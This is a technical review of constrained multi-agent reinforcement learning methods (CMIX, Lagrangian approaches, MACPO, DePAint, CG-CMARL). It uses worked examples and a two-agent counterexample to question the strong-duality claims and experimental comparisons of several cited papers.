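Suppose the agents start with t = 0 and explore with ε = 0.1. They play (y,v) in about 90% of steps and (x,u) in 0.25%. If the program keeps the team margins exact, the gap loss is smallest when t is about 0.014, so the agents almost never change their choice. If they had started by playing (x,u) most of the time, the gap loss would have strengthened that choice. In this example, the gap loss reinforces whatever the team already does and does not correct the bias.

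A large β may also make the program's estimates less accurate. For example, the gap disappears at all four joint actions if each agent's two utilities are equal for each action, at 1.5 for x and u and 1 for y and v. The agents then correctly choose x and u, but both estimated margins at (x,v) are 2.5, while the true margins are 5 and 0.

Such averaging can also lead to a violation. If x were worth (10, −5), its average would be 2.5, and agent 1 would still prefer it to y. Choosing x together with u would then give true margins of (9, −1), which violates the second requirement. This case is extreme because the ordinary training error penalizes such estimates, but it shows why a larger β isn't always better.

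*SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses a related penalty on differences between the predicted team cost and the average of the agents' predicted costs. That average is meant to equal the team's cost, so the penalty reduces disagreement between two estimates of the same quantity. CMIX's gap loss instead compares two quantities that can differ even when every estimate is correct.

### The blocker game

Liu and colleagues first tested CMIX on a grid game in which agents must reach the bottom row while blockers move left and right to stop them. The reward is mostly −1 per step, and the peak constraint forbids entering cells with traps.

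Entering any other cell has a cost of 0.1 or 1.0, and the average constraint limits the mean cost per agent per step to 0.3. A five-step route can include one cell with a cost of 1.0, for an average of 0.28, but two would raise the average to 0.46. The best strategy that satisfies both constraints takes five steps.

The comparison included independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX, none of which accounted for the constraints. The only constrained baseline was C-IQL, which Liu and colleagues made by extending independent Q-learning similarly to CMIX but without mixing.

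QMIX needed the fewest steps in the end, but it often broke the trap rule, as did VDN and independent Q-learning. Both versions of CMIX needed about as many steps as independent Q-learning. VDN and C-IQL did worse because they either varied more or took longer to converge.

Agents trained with CMIX-M, CMIX-S and C-IQL entered traps while they were learning, and the number of violations fell to nearly zero only after convergence.

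Only CMIX-M kept the average cost below 0.3. CMIX-S and C-IQL slightly exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of CMIX-S to the fact that a single mixing network can represent only a limited range of functions. This is plausible, but a larger shared network would have been a simple way to test it.

### Routing data between vehicles

The larger task involved a mobile network with three radio cells, each with its own base station, and 30 to 60 vehicles. Each vehicle could receive data directly from the base station or through a neighbouring vehicle acting as a relay. An agent in each vehicle chose the path based on what it observed about the candidate relays, such as their delay and data rate.

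The team's reward is the total transmission rate, adjusted for fairness between vehicles. The peak constraint limits the delay on each vehicle's path, and the average constraint limits the mean delay across the network to 60. Liu and colleagues set the links' delays and data rates at random.

The comparison also includes three methods that don't learn. One always uses the direct link, another gives each vehicle the path with the highest data rate, and the third, called DCRA, improves the routes step by step.

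QMIX and VDN earned the highest rewards, again because they ignored the constraints. Both versions of CMIX earned clearly more than the direct links, and CMIX-S also earned more than the rule that picks the fastest path. Independent Q-learning and C-IQL did poorly. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that it is hard to find a consistent strategy for so many agents without mixing.

After convergence, CMIX-M, CMIX-S and C-IQL all met the peak constraint, but only the two versions of CMIX met the average constraint. The direct links sometimes broke the peak constraint, so some vehicles needed a relay to meet it. The table gives the results of the constrained methods in both tasks at the end of training.

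| Method | Blocker game: traps | Blocker game: average cost | Routing: peak delay | Routing: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIX-M | almost none entered | met | met | met |
| CMIX-S | almost none entered | slightly exceeded | met | met |
| C-IQL | almost none entered | slightly exceeded | met | exceeded |

CMIX-M was the only method to meet the average constraint in both tasks, but CMIX-S earned a higher reward in the routing task. Liu and colleagues suggest that CMIX-M has more parameters and so converges less easily in a large task. A designer can't tell in advance which version will do better, and may have to train both.

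### The weight of the gap loss

Liu and colleagues also varied β. In the blocker game, both versions learned more stably and performed better when β was large enough than when it was 0. The effect was stronger for CMIX-M. In the routing task, the gap loss improved CMIX-S, but CMIX-M did worse as β increased.

They again attribute the decline to the number of parameters. Distorted estimates could also explain it, since a large β rewards the program for making the agents' worst cases agree even when they really differ. The experiments report only rewards and violations, which aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Comparing the estimated margins with the true ones at different values of β would help.

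The improvements don't show that the gap loss removes the bias either, because a team that keeps reinforcing its current choice would also learn more stably. A better test would be a small task like the one with x, y, u and v, where the best joint action is known and the agents initially prefer a different one.

### What the comparison leaves open

The paper shows all its results as curves, with shading for the variation, but doesn't state how many runs each curve combines. This makes it hard to assess differences described as slight, such as the excess cost of CMIX-S in the blocker game.

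Comparing CMIX's reward with those of QMIX and VDN doesn't measure how much reward the team loses because of the constraints, since part of the difference may come from CMIX learning less well. Liu and colleagues don't report the best reward that the constraints allow in the routing task, so we can't tell how close CMIX came to it.

As expected, CMIX also respects limits better than QMIX, VDN and independent Q-learning, which were never trained to respect them. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise classifies VDN and QMIX as methods without explicit constraints. The comparison with C-IQL is more informative because the two methods treat constraints similarly and differ mainly in the mixing. It suggests that mixing helps a team meet average constraints, especially with many agents.

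The CMIX paper doesn't show that the max-min approach handles constraints better than other methods. Liu and colleagues didn't test a Lagrangian method or QMIX with a fixed penalty for each violation. The QMIX baseline would have been easy to add, and it would have shown whether the peak constraints need anything more than a fixed penalty.

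## Lagrangian methods for constrained teams

CMIX looks for the policy with the highest worst margin. The main alternative keeps the team's return as the goal and charges a price for violations. This price is the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, and the method maximises the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ γ^t r] + Σ_k λ_k E[Σ γ^t r_k], with every λ_k ≥ 0

The second expectation is the margin of constraint k. For fixed prices, L is the return for a single reward, r + Σ λ_k r_k, so any ordinary learning algorithm can try to maximise it. A team can even use QMIX without a gap loss, because there is only one quantity to split among the agents. After each round of learning, the program adjusts the prices:

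λ_k ← max(0, λ_k − η × margin of constraint k)

where η sets the step size. The price rises while the team violates the constraint and falls when there is margin to spare.

### A price for energy

The doorway robot from the CMIX example can go immediately, with a return of 70.19 and an energy margin of −2, or wait one step, with a return of 62.17 and a margin of 1. With η = 0.5, the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and changes as follows.

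| Price | Lagrangian if it goes | Lagrangian if it waits | Choice | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.19 | 62.17 | go | 1 |
| 1 | 68.19 | 63.17 | go | 2 |
| 2 | 66.19 | 64.17 | go | 3 |
| 3 | 64.19 | 65.17 | wait | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 65.19 | 64.67 | go | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 63.19 | 65.67 | wait | 3 |

From here the last three rows repeat forever. The robot goes immediately in a third of its runs, the best mixture the energy limit allows, and its average return is 64.84. The program found this mixture without a target return, which CMIX needs.

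However, the mixture of waiting and going comes from changes in the Lagrange multiplier during training. If training stops and the robot keeps its last policy, it either always waits, which loses some return, or always goes, which breaks the limit. When the multiplier is about 2.67, both options are equally good, so the Lagrangian doesn't determine how often the robot should choose each.

### The duality gap

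Let P* be the highest return of any policy that meets the constraints, and let d(λ) be the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies, including those that violate the constraints. A policy that meets the constraints has no negative margins, so its Lagrangian is at least its return for every λ ≥ 0. Therefore d(λ) is also at least P* for every λ ≥ 0. The lowest value of d(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is the *dual value* D*, and D* − P* is the *duality gap*.

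For the doorway robot, d(λ) is the larger of 70.19 − 2λ and 62.17 + λ. Its minimum is 64.84, at λ ≈ 2.67. If the robot may mix the two options, P* is also 64.84 and the duality gap is zero. If it had to use the same option in every run, P* would be 62.17 and the gap would be about 2.67.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a single agent whenever the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin. The second requirement is known as *Slater's condition*.

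Their proof uses the *occupation measure*, which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The return and all the margins are weighted sums of rewards, with these shares as the weights. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its return and margins are averages too. A limit halfway between two others therefore allows at least the average of their best returns, which means the best achievable return is a concave function of the limits. Together with Slater's condition, this makes the duality gap zero.

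Paternain and colleagues also show that using a neural network policy loses little compared with allowing any policy. If the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state, the shares differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 0.1 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. But zero duality gap concerns the best achievable values, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent respects the constraints while it learns. Calculating d(λ) exactly also requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each λ.

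### Two agents without a shared coin

The proof works only if the agent can average any two policies. A small example, which is not from any of the papers, shows that a team whose members act independently can't always do this.

Two agents each choose 0 or 1, once. The team earns a reward of 1 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. The cost is 0 if both choose 0, and 1 otherwise. The expected cost may not exceed 0.5.

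If the agents see the same coin toss, they can both choose 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Their expected reward and expected cost are then both 0.5. No strategy does better, because the team incurs the cost whenever it earns the reward.

Without a shared coin, agents 1 and 2 choose 1 independently, with probabilities p and q. The expected reward is pq, and the expected cost is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The best choice within the limit is p = q = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293, which gives an expected reward of about 0.086. The agents lose so much reward because they often incur the cost when only one of them has chosen 1.

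With multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is 0.5λ if both agents choose 0, 1 − 0.5λ if both choose 1, and −0.5λ if they differ. The agents can reach either of the first two outcomes without sharing a coin, so the dual function d(λ) is the larger of 0.5λ and 1 − 0.5λ. Its minimum is 0.5, at λ = 1. The dual value is therefore 0.5 whether or not the agents share a coin, and for independent agents the duality gap is about 0.414.

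If the expected cost is limited to b, the best reward is b with a shared coin and (1 − √(1 − b))² without one.

| Limit on expected cost | Best with a shared coin (also the dual value) | Best with independent choices | Duality gap for independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.414 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

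The values in the independent column are not concave in the limit. The value at a limit of 0.5 is far below the average of the values at limits of 0 and 1, so the single-agent proof does not apply here.

The gap also affects learning, because no multiplier leads the agents to p = q = 0.293. At every multiplier, at least one matching pair of fixed actions has a higher Lagrangian. An algorithm that always finds the best joint action switches between having both agents choose 0 and having both choose 1 as the multiplier moves above and below 1. Over many rounds, its average behavior matches the shared coin, because all agents react to the same multiplier. But any single policy it keeps at the end either gets no reward or exceeds the limit.

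Agents that improve their policies separately can do worse. Suppose both currently choose 1. If one switches to 0, the team loses the reward but still incurs the cost. So neither agent gains by switching alone, however large the Lagrange multiplier grows, and the team can exceed the limit forever.

QMIX also has difficulty here. When the Lagrange multiplier is 1, the team does best if both agents choose the same action, so each agent's better action depends on the other's, as in the doorway example.

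### Two incompatible claims

Papers disagree about whether cooperative teams can have a duality gap. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, state a theorem that there is no gap, a property called *strong duality*. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, write that the gap can be positive and cite earlier work for this. The agents randomise independently in both papers, so the disagreement isn't simply about whether they share a source of randomness.

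Kahe and Kebriaei's agents choose based only on the current state, whereas Khan and Subramanian's can use everything they have observed, including any observations they share. This memory can partly replace a coin. If the example repeats forever with γ = 0.9, the agents can both choose 0 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and 1 at the steps in between. On a per-step scale, their discounted reward and cost are then both about 0.474, close to the 0.5 that a coin allows. A warning light that both agents can see and that is on half the time would work as well as a coin.

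But memory doesn't help if the agents choose only once. The example fits Khan and Subramanian's model if the first joint action leads to a final state with no further rewards or costs, and the agents share no random signal before they choose. The costs are bounded, the agents have finitely many actions, and choosing 0 together keeps the cost strictly below the limit. The theorem's conditions all hold, but the gap is 0.414, so the theorem can't be true as stated.

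The error seems to lie in how the proof averages strategies. It uses a minimax theorem that needs a convex set of strategies on which the Lagrangian, written as a cost, is convex too. There are two ways to average "both choose 0" and "both choose 1":

- Averaging the joint probabilities gives the shared coin. At a price of 1, its Lagrangian is 0.5, the same as for each of the two original strategies. But independent agents can't play it.
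- Averaging each agent's own probabilities gives two separate coins. Independent agents can play this, but they differ half the time, and the Lagrangian falls to 0.

The proof derives the Lagrangian's convexity by averaging the agents' strategies jointly, but applies it to a set of strategies that allows only separate averaging. Letting the agents draw a shared random number before each run and remember it would probably repair the theorem, because the set would then allow joint averaging.

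Khan and Subramanian (2023) present the same theorem in a longer paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*. They analyse the team through an imaginary coordinator, which uses the information all agents share to tell each one how to act on its private information. The real agents could not reproduce a random choice without a shared source of randomness, so the coordinator is not allowed to choose these instructions at random and cannot use the coin that the example needs.

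Some of their practical results don't depend on the disputed theorem. They note that a policy can be optimal for the best multiplier λ and still violate the constraints. They also derive an upper bound on the best λ, which is useful because programs usually cap λ. In the example, the reward can exceed that of the safe choice by at most 1, and the safe choice has a margin of 0.5, so λ never needs to exceed 1/0.5 = 2.

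Kahe and Kebriaei solve the dual problem even though the duality gap may be positive. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the Lagrange multipliers for the team-wide constraints, adjusts it using its own costs, and averages it with its neighbours' estimates. They prove that the estimates converge to a common value. They also show that the final policy meets the constraints if the final multipliers are strictly between zero and their cap.

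The convergence result assumes that the learned policy is unique for each value of the Lagrange multipliers and changes continuously with them. The two-agent example violates this assumption, because the best joint action jumps from both agents choosing 1 to both choosing 0 when the multiplier passes 1. The result therefore doesn't cover the case where the gap matters most.

### Staying safe between updates

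A Lagrangian method raises the penalty for violating a constraint only after the team has violated it, so violations during training are to be expected. Gu, Kuba and colleagues designed *multi-agent constrained policy optimisation* (MACPO), published in 2021, to avoid them. It extends constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method that limits the size of each policy update so that predictions of whether the new policy will satisfy the constraints remain reliable.

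The agents update their policies one at a time, each taking the earlier updates into account. In theory, the team's return never falls from one round to the next, and the policy satisfies its average constraints after every round.

The guarantee assumes that the first joint policy is already safe and that the program can calculate returns and costs exactly. It also assumes that each agent's costs depend directly only on the state and its own action, so it does not cover the cost in the two-agent example. The neural network version uses estimates and approximations, so an update can break a constraint in practice. A safe first policy is easy to find if the robots can stand still, but harder to find for vehicles already moving.

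The same paper introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds learned multipliers to MAPPO. It is simpler than MACPO, but it has the usual weakness of Lagrangian methods that the multipliers adjust only after a violation. Hassan, Wadith and colleagues (*DePAint*, 2023) object that MACPO relies on centralized training, which could become a bottleneck for larger teams.

### Training without a centre

Like CMIX, DePAint handles both peak and average constraints, but it has no central trainer. Each agent has its own reward and constraints and communicates only with its neighbours in a network. The agents try to maximise the average of their returns. They all observe the full state, so the method doesn't address the partial views CMIX was designed for.

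Hassan and colleagues first turn the peak constraints into average ones by subtracting a large constant M from agent i's average-constraint signal whenever the agent breaks its peak limit. M has to be larger than the highest margin the agent could have. Each agent then has a Lagrangian with its own return, margin and multiplier λ_i.

Each agent also keeps a copy of the whole team's policy. In every round, it goes through these steps:

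1. It collects a batch of runs and estimates how changes to the policy would affect its own return and margin.
2. It smooths these estimates over successive rounds, because estimates from a few runs vary a lot.
3. It exchanges information with its neighbours to track the average estimate across the team.
4. It adjusts its copy of the policy and its multiplier, and averages both with those of its neighbours.

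The averaging makes the copies of the policy converge, so the agents reach one joint policy even though none of them has access to all the rewards.

As in CMIX, a late or rare violation may lower the expected margin too little to make it negative. DePAint's runs have a fixed length, so a larger M than the paper requires can deal with late violations. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and a margin of at most 10, M must exceed about 27 for runs of 100 steps. But no fixed M makes the expected margin negative for every rare violation.

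Averaging the multipliers causes another problem, which Hassan and colleagues do not discuss. Their constraints are separate, so each needs its own multiplier. Suppose one robot has a margin of 3 and another is breaking its limit, with a margin of −1. The second robot's multiplier should rise, but the algorithm as printed moves the two multipliers toward each other and adjusts both by the average margin, which is 1, so both fall. Averaging makes sense in Kahe and Kebriaei's method, where all agents estimate the multiplier for the same constraint. In DePAint, it tends to enforce only the average of the agents' constraints.

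The privacy claim is also weaker than it sounds. The agents never send their individual rewards or costs, but the first message an agent sends about its multiplier contains its estimated margin, and the paper gives no formal proof of privacy.

Hassan and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a *stationary point*, where small changes to the policy no longer improve the Lagrangian. A stationary point need not be the best policy, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the constraints hold there. In the two-agent example, both agents choosing 1 can be a stationary point for any value of the Lagrange multiplier.

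### DePAint against CMIX

Hassan and colleagues tested DePAint in two simulated tasks with five random seeds each. In cooperative navigation, three to five agents had to reach their own landmarks without colliding. The average constraint was on the distance to the nearest other agent, and the peak constraint kept each agent inside a box. The other task divided two to five agents into predators and prey.

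The results were similar whether the agents communicated in a ring, in two groups, or all with each other. This is useful evidence for four and five agents, but with three agents, a ring already connects every pair. In navigation, the return rose during training while the signal for the average constraint fell. This would be expected if the agents began well within the limit and gave up some of that margin for reward, but the paper's discussion doesn't state whether they stayed within it.

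DePAint is one of the few methods whose designers compared it directly with CMIX. Both methods did well with three agents, but DePAint earned a higher return with four and five. Hassan and colleagues conclude that DePAint scales better because it is decentralised. The evidence for this is thin, since Liu and colleagues had already tested CMIX with up to 60 vehicles.

More importantly, the comparison covers only the return. A method can often get a higher return by violating its constraints more, as QMIX and VDN did in the tests of CMIX. Without data on both methods' violations, DePAint's higher return doesn't show that it solves the constrained problem better.

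In the predator task, a predator gains 1 when it catches a prey, and the prey loses 1. With one predator and one prey, their average reward would always be 0, and the team would have nothing to learn. But the reported returns rise, so the reward used in the experiments probably included something the description omits.

### Prices in a graph of pairs

In DePAint, every agent must learn about the whole team's policy. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead breaks the problem into pairs of agents. Its method, CG-CMARL, assumes that the team's reward and each constraint signal are sums of terms that each depend on only two agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and all pairs share one neural network.

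The network has two outputs, or *heads*, for each pair of actions. The primary head estimates the return, and the cost head estimates the future constraint signal, which is 0 without collisions and negative with them. The program combines them when the agents act:

Q = Q_prim + λ Q_cost

Suppose one joint action has a primary value of 10 and a cost value of −5, and another has 9 and −1. The agents choose the first at λ = 0 and the second at any λ above 0.25. Because λ is used only in making this choice, a user can change it after training. Most Lagrangian methods would need retraining for each new λ.

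An agent belongs to several pairs, and the best action for one pair may not be the best for another, so the agents need to find the joint action with the highest total over all pairs. With ten agents and five actions, there are almost 10 million joint actions but only 45 × 25 = 1,125 pair values. An algorithm called *Max-Sum* works with the pair values instead of listing every joint action. For each action of agent i, the pair (i, k) sends agent i the best value the pair could achieve, given the messages agent k has received from its other pairs. After several rounds, each agent adds up the values it has received for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

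Max-Sum finds the exact optimum if the graph has no loops. With three or more agents, the graph of all pairs has loops, so the result is approximate. The program damps the messages to keep them from oscillating.

### Testing the claims for CG-CMARL

The paper restricts the team to independent policies, in which each agent chooses actions based on its own local state. It claims that strong duality holds under Slater's condition and cites Paternain and colleagues. Their theorem covers a single agent that can use any policy, and the two-agent example shows that the result doesn't extend to teams restricted to independent policies.

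To match the paper's setting, let the two agents repeat their choice forever, with one local state each. The structural assumptions and Slater's condition hold because neither agent's state affects the other's, the two agents form a single pair, and choosing 0 together strictly satisfies the limit. With γ = 0.9, the best independent policy that meets the limit earns about 0.86 in total, but the dual value is 5. Policies can't depend on time here, so the agents can't take turns by counting steps. The paper also states that convergence to the optimal Lagrange multiplier implies an optimal policy. At the optimal multiplier of 1, however, the best joint actions again either earn nothing or break the limit.

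This problem is easier to fix in practice than in the theorem. CG-CMARL's agents exchange messages before every action, so they could also share a random number and use it to coordinate their actions. The program already does something similar during training by adding the same random noise to the pair values for all agents. With shared randomness and full information, the team can act as a single agent, and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies.

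Another problem is that the cost head predicts the future costs of a policy that maximises only the primary reward, while the agents choose actions using the combined values. The paper acknowledges that its convergence guarantees therefore do not strictly apply to the policy the agents follow. It argues that the mismatch makes the agents more cautious, because the cost head predicts more collisions than will occur.

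This isn't always true. Suppose a team can take corridor A or corridor B. Corridor B has a primary value of 10 and a cost value of −5, whatever the team does later. Corridor A leads to a fork where one exit gives 10 and −10, and the other gives 9.9 and no collisions. The cost head's estimate is based on the exit worth 10, so corridor A gets a cost value of −10. At every positive multiplier, the team then prefers corridor B and has collisions there, although at any multiplier above 0.01 it would have chosen the harmless exit from corridor A. The mismatch therefore leads to more collisions, and no positive multiplier corrects it.

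The paper suggests another version, in which a single network takes λ as input and learns the best policy for each value of λ. This would remove the mismatch, but the network would need more training data. The paper leaves the experiments to future work.

### Results for three to ten agents

The experiments used a navigation task in which 3, 4, 6 or 10 agents had to cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. The researchers trained one model for each team size, then varied the Lagrange multiplier and measured collisions and *coverage*, the share of landmarks with an agent nearby at the end of an episode.

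With three agents and penalty weights between 0.05 and 1, coverage was 70–82%, with what the paper describes as 93–99% safety. With a weight near 0, both measures got worse because several agents headed for the same landmark and collided. At weights of 5 or more, the agents moved erratically to avoid predicted collisions and sometimes caused new ones, so a higher weight doesn't always make the team safer.

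The baselines were independent Q-learning, QMIX, a coordination-graph method without constraints, MAPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO-Lagrangian learned its own weight for collisions, while each of the others was trained with three weights. According to the paper, the best settings of CG-CMARL matched or exceeded the coverage of every baseline at the same safety level. The lead was smaller with ten agents. MAPPO reached similar coverage at some settings, but its results varied more.

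The comparison somewhat favours CG-CMARL because it could be tuned by trying many penalty weights and keeping the best, while each baseline had at most three settings. Teams of more than four also used smaller agents, with the radius falling from 0.08 to about 0.05 for ten agents. This made collisions easier to avoid for all methods, so the results don't show how team size alone affects safety.

The task also differs from what the theory assumes in two ways. First, whether a landmark is covered depends on the nearest of all the agents, so the coverage reward is not a sum of terms that each depend on only one pair. Second, the experiments set the limit at zero collisions. No policy can stay strictly below that limit, so Slater's condition fails. As a result, the multiplier can never fall during training, and it rises after every episode with a collision until it reaches its cap.

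A limit of zero therefore doesn't produce zero collisions in this task, and the user has to choose the final Lagrange multiplier by hand. This makes CG-CMARL more useful for exploring the trade-off between coverage and collisions than for enforcing a fixed limit. The experiment didn't compare CG-CMARL with CMIX and included no separate peak constraint, so the results don't show which method would handle CMIX's mix of constraints better.
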